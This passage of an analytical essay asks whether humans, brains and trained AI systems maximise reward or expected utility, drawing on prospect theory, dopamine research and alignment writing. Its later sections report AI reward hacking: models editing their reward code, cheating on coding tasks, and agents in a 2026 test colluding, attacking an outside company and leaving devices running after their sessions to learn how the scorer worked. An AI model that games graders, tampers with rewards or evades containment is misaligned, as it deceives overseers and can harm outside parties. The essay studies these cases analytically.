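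Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so holding both preferences again violates expected utility theory.

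### Prospect theory

The reference point in prospect theory is usually what a person has now. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992, the value of gaining or losing x dollars from that point is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

and the distorted weight that replaces a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These numbers are their estimates for a typical participant. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, since it makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain.

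Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of $25. To isolate the effect of the probability weights, we use the same value function in expected utility theory and prospect theory, with v(25) ≈ 17.0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1 × 17.0 = 1.70, which is the value of a certain $1.83. In prospect theory, w(0.1) is about 0.186, so the gamble's value is 0.186 × 17.0 ≈ 3.17, which is the value of a certain $3.70. If the alternative is $2.50 in cash, an expected utility maximiser with this utility function takes the cash, and a person who fits prospect theory takes the gamble.

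If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the weight is only about 0.71. The gamble is then worth about $17 in prospect theory and about $22 in expected utility theory. The person therefore seems to like risk when a win is unlikely and to dislike it when a win is likely. The pattern reverses for losses. She would pay $3.34 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, but she would rather risk a likely loss than pay the average loss to avoid it. Researchers call this the *fourfold pattern*.

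The weights also explain the choices between 2,400 and 2,500 pounds. Reducing the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by about 0.09, but reducing it from 34% to 33% lowers the weight by only about 0.005. People who fit the theory will give up a better prize to avoid the first reduction, but the second has little effect on their choices.

Because the theory measures outcomes from a reference point, it also implies that rewording the options can change people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would certainly save 200 people and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When the descriptions counted deaths instead, so that 400 people would certainly die under that programme, only 22% chose it. A utility function over lives ranks the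 programmes the same way in both versions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect does not depend on gaps in the descriptions, such as "200 will be saved" not saying what happens to the other 400.

### How well expected utility predicts choices

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating the amounts of money. They compared answers to pairs of questions, as Allais did. Of the 13 comparisons, 12 replicated in the combined data, and the Allais comparison replicated in every country. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reversal between gains and losses, which replicated in 73% of tests.

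About 44% of the answers fitted expected utility theory and 91% fitted prospect theory. The scoring favours prospect theory, because Ruggeri and colleagues counted every answer that fitted expected utility as fitting prospect theory too. The Allais pair, for example, has four possible combinations of answers. Two of them fit expected utility, while those two and the combination that Allais predicted fit prospect theory. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would therefore fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three quarters of the time. Compared with those rates, 91% is less impressive and 44% is worse than it looks. But Kahneman and Tversky selected these questions because they expected people to violate expected utility theory, so the 44% does not tell us how well the theory describes risky choices in general.

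Expected utility theory does better on a much broader set of problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. For each theory, they trained a neural network that could learn any utility function or weighting function but had to combine them as the theory prescribes. The utility function for money learned under expected utility theory was therefore close to the best possible for that theory. The researchers then counted how often each network picked the gamble that most participants preferred.

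| Model | What it allows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any distortion of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Different functions for different problems | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

A coin toss would pick the more popular gamble half the time. The unconstrained network improves on that by about 35 percentage points and expected utility by about 31, or nine tenths as much. Distorted probabilities add less than one point. This measure is coarse, since a model can pick the right gamble and still predict a majority of 55% when the true figure is 90%. Even so, assuming that people maximise expected utility sacrifices little accuracy if the aim is only to predict which of two gambles most people will take.

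In both classic theories, a gamble's value does not depend on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues found that dropping this restriction improved predictions more than any of the earlier steps had, which suggests that people judge a gamble partly by comparing it with the other one on offer. This counts against every model that ranks options by a fixed number, including de Blanc's and Hutter's as well as expected utility, because in such models the value of a policy does not depend on which other policies are available.

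The mixture of theories recovers most of the lost accuracy with four simple parts: two utility functions, one of them loss-averse, and two weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities undistorted. How it blends them depends on the gambles on offer. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead assigns a fixed probability to choosing the worse gamble. Some participants did choose the worse gamble, which nobody who prefers more money to less should do, and inattention is a likelier explanation than an unusual utility function.

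In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) studied a stranger violation, in which people would rather let chance decide between two lotteries than choose either one. If one lottery has an expected utility of 6 and the other 4, a fair coin toss between them is worth 5, so an expected utility maximiser would never prefer the toss to both. Earlier experiments had found such preferences to be common. They could reflect a real taste for mixing, random error, or uncertainty about what one wants. Adeney found that less than 15% of observations fitted preferences that would produce a real taste for mixing, so most of these choices probably result from uncertainty or random error.

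### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) extended the data-driven approach beyond gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama, a large language model released by Meta, and trained it further on ordinary-language descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million human choices. The experiments covered memory and learning as well as decision-making. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the choices so far. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did. It also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

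Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test, in which it recalled up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks and found that Centaur still beat the specialised models on some of them. Centaur may have been relying on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as people's tendency to repeat their last choice, without using any information about the participants' goals.

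Neither criticism shows that Centaur's predictions are wrong for the experiments it was built on. But those predictions are little help in deciding whether people maximise expected utility, because Centaur contains no utility function that anyone can inspect. It could predict choices accurately whether participants maximise something or follow habits. Like the unconstrained network, it is mainly useful here for measuring how much of human choice a simpler theory leaves unexplained.

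### Risk or complexity?

People may violate expected utility because they have unusual attitudes to risk, or because they find gambles hard to value. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea called a *mirror*, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values that mirror at less than $22.50 will turn down offers that would have earned her more money.

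The participants nevertheless undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few. Averaged over the tasks, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly with mirrors also tended to show them strongly with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

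If that is right, the maximisation claim fails in more cases than Allais thought, because it fails even when the outcome is certain. But expected utility also becomes easier to defend as an account of what people want, because choices that depart from it may be mistakes, just as a shopper who adds up her bill wrongly may pay more than she wants to.

Uri Simonsohn disputed the finding on the blog Data Colada, using a re-analysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median value of each mirror was at or close to the correct amount, while the median values of lotteries still followed prospect theory. About 21% of participants put a higher value on a strictly worse set of boxes, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

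Simonsohn argued that confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. With 10 full boxes, the correct value is $2.50 but the average answer is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. With 90 full boxes, the correct value is $22.50 but the average answer is $20.50. The averages are too high for small chances and too low for large ones, even though nobody has distorted anything and the median answer is correct in both cases.

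In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) showed that the average mirror values still followed the fourfold pattern among participants who had made no errors on the questions. He also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that they made fewer errors as they went along. About three quarters of the wrong valuations erred in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong. These are fair replies to the charge that he had mistaken confused people for normal ones. They are weaker against Simonsohn's arithmetic, because random answers also err mostly in that direction. When the correct value is $2.50, for example, nine tenths of the scale lies above it. Careless people would also tend to be careless with both mirrors and lotteries, which would produce a correlation.

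A direct choice between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25 avoids the problem, since random answers push the result towards an even split. In Wu's experiment with direct choices, according to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but treated the corresponding mirrors alike. But only half of them took the 10% lottery, so prospect theory did not predict the choices especially well either. Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which direct choices about mirrors were nearly identical to choices about lotteries. The two results conflict, and better data on direct choices would help resolve this more than another re-analysis of the boxes.

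Later criticism focused on how Oprea obtained the valuations. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports a test in which 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Participants who passed the test valued the mirrors much closer to their correct values.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepted the basic finding but rejected the conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky had called the patterns irrational in 1979 and derived them from general features of perception, such as being more sensitive to changes in brightness or temperature than to absolute levels. He argued that the patterns should therefore also appear without risk, and that finding them there supports prospect theory. Oprea answered Simonsohn similarly, saying it was "not quite right" that he rejected the theory, since people had long disagreed about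 what it describes.

None of these critics thinks that people value lotteries as expected utility theory predicts. They disagree about whether the deviations are tastes or mistakes, which matters mainly for giving advice or setting policy. There is independent evidence that difficulty matters. Across a million decisions on about 11,000 choice problems, people chose less consistently when the lotteries were more complex, and the extra noise can look like dislike of risk. Mistakes remain hard to tell from tastes, and when economists compared three methods of doing so in 2026, they found that the methods classified different risky choices as mistakes.

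### Good use of limited computation

A person who makes mistakes may still be making good use of a limited brain. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) developed this idea in *Resource-rational analysis*. They begin with the problem that a person faces, then describe the strategies that a mind with certain limits could carry out. Among those strategies, they look for the one with the highest value of

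expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the computation

They compare its predictions with what people do and, if necessary, revise their assumptions about the mind's limits.

Suppose Mia is choosing between two restaurants, one of which would give her a better evening 70% of the time. She doesn't know which one, but she can imagine evenings one by one and pick the restaurant that wins most of them. She picks the better restaurant with probability 0.7 if she imagines one evening, 0.784 if she imagines three, and 0.922 if she imagines eleven. If the right choice is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and each imagined evening subtracts 0.5, then imagining one evening is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Imagining three is worth 7.84 − 1.5 = 6.34, and imagining eleven is worth 9.22 − 5.5 = 3.72. Mia does best to imagine one evening, even though she will pick the worse restaurant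 three times in ten.

This approach can also explain why people give too much weight to unlikely extremes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argued that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes should imagine disasters and jackpots more often than they occur, because overlooking one could lead to a much worse decision. This makes her overestimate their probability, as people do in prospect theory, even though her strategy is about the best available to her.

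The maximisation claim can still be defended only in a revised form, that people choose good strategies for making decisions. The original claim, that people pick the option with the highest expected utility, fails because Mia often does not do so. The argument also does not support AIXI as a description of human beings, because AIXI has unlimited computation and so does not need shortcuts.

Working out the best number of evenings would be just as hard for Mia as choosing a restaurant properly, and it would also take time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths avoid an endless series of such calculations by allowing that evolution and learning could have given people good strategies, which people then apply without working out why they are good. Their theory is therefore closer to an as-if model than to a description of deliberate calculation.

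The most serious objection to the theory is that it can fit any behaviour if the theorist is free to choose the penalty for thinking. If each imagined evening carries a penalty of 0.1, Mia should imagine eleven. If the penalty is 2.5, she should toss a coin without imagining any. Whether she is careful, hasty or completely thoughtless, some penalty makes her behaviour optimal, so a theorist who calculates the penalty from her behaviour has not explained that behaviour.

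The theory becomes testable if the theorist has to assume that imagining an evening takes the same effort in a new situation. If Mia imagines exactly one evening when the right choice is worth 10, the effort of imagining each evening must lower her utility by between 0.42 and 2. If the right choice is instead worth 100, she should imagine at least five evenings for any value in that range. If she still imagines only one, she isn't using the best of these strategies, and the theorist can save the theory only by claiming that imagining now takes more effort.

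In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested the effect of high stakes on 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered problems that often mislead people, such as judging a probability, where people tend to ignore how common something is. Very high payments made them spend about 40% more time on the problems but improved their answers only slightly, if at all. The extra time fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward. The lack of much improvement is harder to explain if the students were choosing the best strategy, unless no better one was available. Defenders of the theory can always say that none was, but they would then be choosing the available strategies as freely as critics say they can already choose the costs.

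## Whether brains and machines trained by reward pursue the reward signal

The evidence so far has come from people's choices and their answers to questions, but a defender of the descriptive reading can also appeal to how brains learn. Brains seem to learn from an internal reward signal, and engineers train some AI systems on a numerical reward. If such learners come to pursue the signal that trained them, then AIXI, whose only goal is reward, roughly describes animals and some machines.

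### Learning from errors in predicted reward

A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it predicted. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys' brains with temporal difference learning, an algorithm that learns from such errors. The learner keeps an estimate V(t) of the total reward still to come in the current trial. At each step it computes

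δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things are going better than predicted, so the learner raises its estimate.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 1, and let the learner correct its estimate by half of each error. The learner cannot predict the light, so we can set the value of waiting at 0. The error when the light comes on is then the value of the light, and the error when the juice arrives is 1 minus that value.

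| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice doesn't arrive after long training, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behaved in much the same way. The monkeys had to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice. Before training, most of these neurons fired in a short burst after the juice came. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice should have come.

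Schultz and colleagues also describe older experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate these neurons through an electrode. The rats often chose the bar over food and sex, perhaps because they wanted the signal itself. But the signal may instead strengthen whatever the rat has just done, in which case the rat would keep pressing the bar whether or not it wanted anything. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

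The recordings count against the simplest version of the claim, that animals want bursts of dopamine, because a trained monkey gets no burst from the juice but still drinks it. The burst moves to the light (the two errors in each row of the table add up to 1), so one could reply that the monkey still gets it. But if the light were predictable too, the formula would give no burst at any point, and people who have lunch at noon every day still eat it. A more defensible version of the claim is that animals want r(t), which stands for whatever in the brain measures the juice.

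### Looking back from the reward

Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction errors. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn mainly by searching their memory after a reward for events that precede rewards more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

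Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and one drop of juice follows each time. The forward probability, that juice follows a tone, is 100%. The backward probability, that a tone came before a drop of juice, is also 100%. If 100 more drops arrive unannounced between the tones, the forward probability stays at 100% but the backward probability falls to 50%.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In one, the mice received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, whereas the prediction-error theory implies that it should start high and then shrink a little, because the earliest drops should be the most surprising. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just learning to like sugar. In another test, the researchers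 increased the delay between a tone and the sugar water from 3 seconds to 9. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly, even though a reward that takes three times as long to arrive should be worth less.

The main experimental reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice with a cue followed by rewards, then added extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without a cue reduced both the licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but extra rewards that followed a different cue reduced neither. This difference is hard to explain with the backward-looking theory, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards in both cases.

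A prediction-error model can explain the difference if it includes the waits between trials. Unannounced drops make waiting valuable, so the cue adds less value when it appears. If waiting is worth 0.3 and the cue is worth 1, the error at the cue is 0.7. When another cue announces the extra drops, the animal has no reason to expect one in the next few seconds until that cue appears, so waiting stays nearly worthless. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concluded that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors relative to what the animal believes is happening.

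*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 paper that defends the backward-looking theory, called this interpretation premature. If the mice treat the two cues as the same kind of signal, a signal of that kind still precedes every reward when the extra rewards are announced, and the backward figure stays at 100%.

Another result favours the alternatives to standard prediction-error models. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone meant sugar water, leaving either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average, and the mice with long waits needed 8.8, so both groups took about an hour and a half to learn. Standard models don't predict that the total time would be about the same, because they let the theorist choose how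 much is learned per trial. A model that learns backwards from each reward does predict it.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), who support the prediction-error theory, call its original form "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. An article in The Transmitter, *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, defends the theory as a simplification by comparing useful models to the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys strictly.

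Whether dopamine only drives learning or also prompts action matters more for the question of what animals want. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) found that when extra rewards weakened the link between cue and reward, mice's licking followed their dopamine response rather than the value a standard model assigned to the cue. So dopamine may help to drive behaviour directly. But even if dopamine prompts an action, it need not be the animal's goal.

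### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is closer in form to a perception-based model. It describes an organism as acting to make its observations match its predictions. The framework represents a person's preference for a normal body temperature as a high predicted probability of sensing about 37°C, and treats putting on a coat as a way to make that prediction come true.

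Let P(o) be the probability that the organism's preferences give to observation o, and Q(o | π) the probability of o if it follows policy π. In the simple case where each state of the world produces only one observation, the organism picks the policy with the lowest value of

G(π) = Σₒ Q(o | π) · ln( Q(o | π) / P(o) )

which measures how far the expected observations are from the preferred ones. Suppose that a lizard's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. A burrow that is always warm gets a score of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. A rock that is warm nine times in ten matches the preferences exactly and gets 0, so the lizard picks the rock.

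If the lizard instead maximised expected utility, with ln P(o) as its utility, it would pick the burrow, which scores −0.105 against −0.325 for the rock. The two rules differ because G also favours observations that resolve the lizard's uncertainty. This version of active inference therefore satisfies the domain claim but not the maximisation claim.

A modeller who thinks lizards prefer the burrow can raise the probability of feeling warm to 0.999, and the formula will then favour the burrow. More generally, a modeller can turn any table of utilities U(o) into a preference distribution by making P(o) proportional to e^U(o). Some versions of the theory put the preferences on hidden states of the world instead of observations. This freedom lets the framework describe many animals, including ones that care about the world itself.

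The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in *The Math is not the Territory* (2021) that the free energy principle, the mathematics behind active inference, is a model structure that scientists can interpret in different ways. On this view, it is a mistake to demand that the principle be falsifiable, because evidence can only count for or against the particular models that people build with it.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), criticised a related practice of drawing metaphysical conclusions from mathematics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off one part of a statistical model from the rest. Statisticians use it to draw inferences, but some writers on active inference treat it as the physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this requires extra philosophical premises that the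 success of the mathematics does not establish. Similarly, a scientist can describe a lizard's preferences with a distribution over observations, but this doesn't show that the lizard contains such a distribution, or that observations are all it cares about.

Particular models can still make testable claims. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (2015) starts from the puzzle that losing dopamine harms animals' performance of a task more than their learning. It proposes that dopamine signals how confident the animal is in its beliefs about which action to take. Experiments could refute that proposal without refuting the framework. So active inference gives the domain claim a convenient notation but no independent evidence that the claim is true of brains.

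### Being shaped by reward and wanting it

Even if brains learn from prediction errors exactly as the formula says, they may not want reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. An example is preferring the reward of eating pizza to the pizza itself. Turner argued that training by reward will not usually produce reward optimisers.

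His explanation is that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. For example, when a person eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in her brain. Just before that, she was thinking about her friends, the shop and the slice in front of her, so those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward become more likely only if she was having them too. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain would learn, similarly holds that such learners come to want the things that preceded reward. A child who enjoys a cake will plan to get more cake, even if she doesn't know that her brain has a reward system.

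Turner later specified that his essay addresses *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. A robot that can either put rubbish in a bin or press the button that delivers its reward shows how they work. Its network gives each action a score, and the odds of one action against the other are e to the power of the difference between the scores. In a basic version with a learning rate of 1, the algorithm raises the score of the chosen action by

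r · (1 − p)

and lowers the other score by the same amount, where r is the reward and p was the probability of the chosen action.

Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of using the bin and a 10% chance of pressing the button. It uses the bin and gets a reward of 1. The bin's score rises by 0.1 and the button's score falls by 0.1. The odds in favour of the bin go from 9 to 9 × e^0.2 ≈ 11, so the probability of pressing the button drops to about 8.3%. This happens even if the button would have given a reward of 100, because the algorithm learns only from what the robot does. If the robot had instead pressed the button and received 100, the button's score would have risen by 90 and the bin's would have fallen by 90. The robot would then press the button practically every time.

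Much therefore depends on whether the robot tries the button during training. Some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions the real world doesn't meet. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Similarly, not everyone who knows that a drug would be extremely rewarding crosses the world to get it. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. If the robot wants tidy rooms by then, it would foresee that pressing the button would change its goals and leave the rooms untidy, so it would refuse.

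AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept and plans to get more of it, whereas a language model trained by policy gradients normally never receives its reward as input. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, whose inputs are text. Unless the text mentions the reward, a utility function over the model's percepts can't depend on it.

Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. His guess agrees with the evidence from the experience machine that people care about their experiences, among other things. This weakens the support his view gets from humans, since the brain is his main example of a capable learner trained by reward.

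### The case that capable agents will want reward

People often argue that training produces agents that pursue reward, because it selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't care chiefly about doing so. He adds that training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours agents that want red objects as strongly as it favours agents that want reward.

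That reply works only if training rewards the agent exactly when it does the intended task. Suppose a grader judges 90 of 100 tasks correctly. On the other 10, it rewards a plausible wrong answer and rejects the right one. An agent that always does the task properly gets 90 rewards, while an agent that gives the grader whatever it will reward gets 100. Ajeya Cotra made an argument of this kind in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A more capable agent is better at spotting the 10 exceptions, so it gains more reward by attending to the grader.

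But an agent can attend to the grader without wanting reward. It may want its answers to get approval, or have a separate habit for each kind of exception, and either way it would earn the same 100 rewards as an agent that wanted reward. Cotra's argument is a good reason to expect capable agents to exploit mistakes in grading, but a weaker reason to expect them to value a signal, let alone a percept.

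Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This claim is most plausible for agents, such as AIXI, that are designed to predict the reward of each possible plan and carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward.

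Whether an agent would tamper with its reward depends on what it thinks reward is. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave an example in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). A box displays a number that reports how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the camera's reading is what counts, the agent receives a reward of 1 and learns that it can get reward however the world is going.

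This is a serious argument about agents that plan for reward and are willing to experiment, and it explains how they could come to care about a percept. It doesn't apply to an agent whose habits were merely strengthened by reward, because that agent has no reason to run the test. Turner and his critics therefore disagree partly about which kind of agent future training will produce. Turner has become less confident since 2022. Language models learn about reward from text before they are trained by reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen.

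### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Before asking whether an AI system wants reward, one might ask whether it has stable preferences at all. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes described in words, then checked whether one utility function could account for the choices. They report that more capable models had more coherent stated preferences.

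This finding goes beyond the trivial fact that some utility function fits any behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues required utility to depend on the outcome described, so a model with circular preferences would have been evidence against their claim. They also tested the maximisation claim by checking whether the value a model assigned to an uncertain outcome matched the average of the values it assigned to the possibilities.

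A system's answers to questions may be a poor guide to what it would do, and critics also doubt that the answers are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested survey methods for measuring the cultural values of language models and found that the results changed with the format of the questions. If a model must pick A or B and cannot say it is indifferent, its answers can look like a preference when they partly reflect the layout of the question. Averaging over layouts can remove some of this noise, but the utility function then describes the average and may not describe the model's answer on any one occasion.

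If these preferences are real, they don't look perception-based. A model whose answers favour saving ten strangers over five will not perceive the strangers in either case. Apart from its own answer, the text it receives is the same whichever option it chooses. The study therefore gives some support to the maximisation claim for language models but none to the domain claim, and it doesn't show that the models pursue reward.

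### Gaming the score

*Reward hacking* is weaker evidence that AI systems pursue reward than it may seem, because researchers use the term for two kinds of behaviour. A system may meet the letter of its task in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to a test instead of working them out. Or it may interfere with the reward itself, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. The great majority of published cases are of the first kind.

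In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward code. The model edited the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This result is worrying because it shows that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering, but a reward optimiser in Turner's sense would have tampered far more often.

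A later experiment at Anthropic supports the distinction between being shaped by reward and wanting it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so if training by reward simply produced a desire for reward, changing the instructions should have made little difference.

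The largest case so far occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked an outside company's computers. OpenAI let three investigators examine the records, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal correct answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they wanted the scorer to pass them anyway.

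These agents resemble a reward optimiser in that they sought a pass without having completed the task, but they would never perceive their score, because each agent stopped running after it submitted its work. Some even set up devices to send information about the scorer to the others after their own runs had ended. An agent that cared only about its percepts would have no reason to prefer a pass it would never see. If these agents wanted anything, they wanted the scorer to have passed them, which is a fact about the world.

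They also acted on a false belief about that fact. They had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the codes. They were pursuing what they believed the scorer would count as success.

Some agents did things that don't fit even a desire for their own score. They volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. METR found that agents often joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some volunteers had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But an agent with nothing to lose should be indifferent to helping if it cares only about its own score, and these agents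 helped. Some may have hoped that the group would find a way to rescue them too.

All of this assumes that what the agents wrote is a guide to their motives. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning with help from AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour. The agents may have had no goal beyond the task, only strong habits of looking for whatever would make a scorer accept their work. Training that rewards passing automatic tests would strengthen such habits even in an agent that had never wanted a reward.

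## Whether an ideal agent should care only about its perceptions

How people, brains and language models behave doesn't settle how an ideally rational agent would choose. If rationality required an agent to care only about its percepts, everyone who refused the experience machine because they cared about reality would be making a mistake, however many of them there were. The claim that an ideal agent should care only about its percepts therefore needs a separate argument.

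### What the axioms leave open

The standard argument for maximising expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1947 they proved that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function if and only if its preferences among *lotteries* (gambles over possible outcomes) satisfy four axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
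- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.

We can find an agent's utility function by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offering the agent a choice between an intermediate outcome and a gamble between the best and worst. We adjust the gamble's chance of the best outcome until the agent is indifferent. That chance is the utility of the intermediate outcome.

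Suppose Clara and Dev each have a sick friend and the two pills described earlier. After pill A the friend lives but seems dead, and after pill B he dies but seems alive. Both Clara and Dev think it best if he lives and seems alive, and worst if he dies and seems dead. Clara is indifferent between pill A and a 90% chance of the best outcome with a 10% chance of the worst, so pill A has a utility of 0.9 for her. She gives pill B a utility of 0.1. Dev cares only about appearances, so he gives pill A a utility of 0 and pill B a utility of 1.

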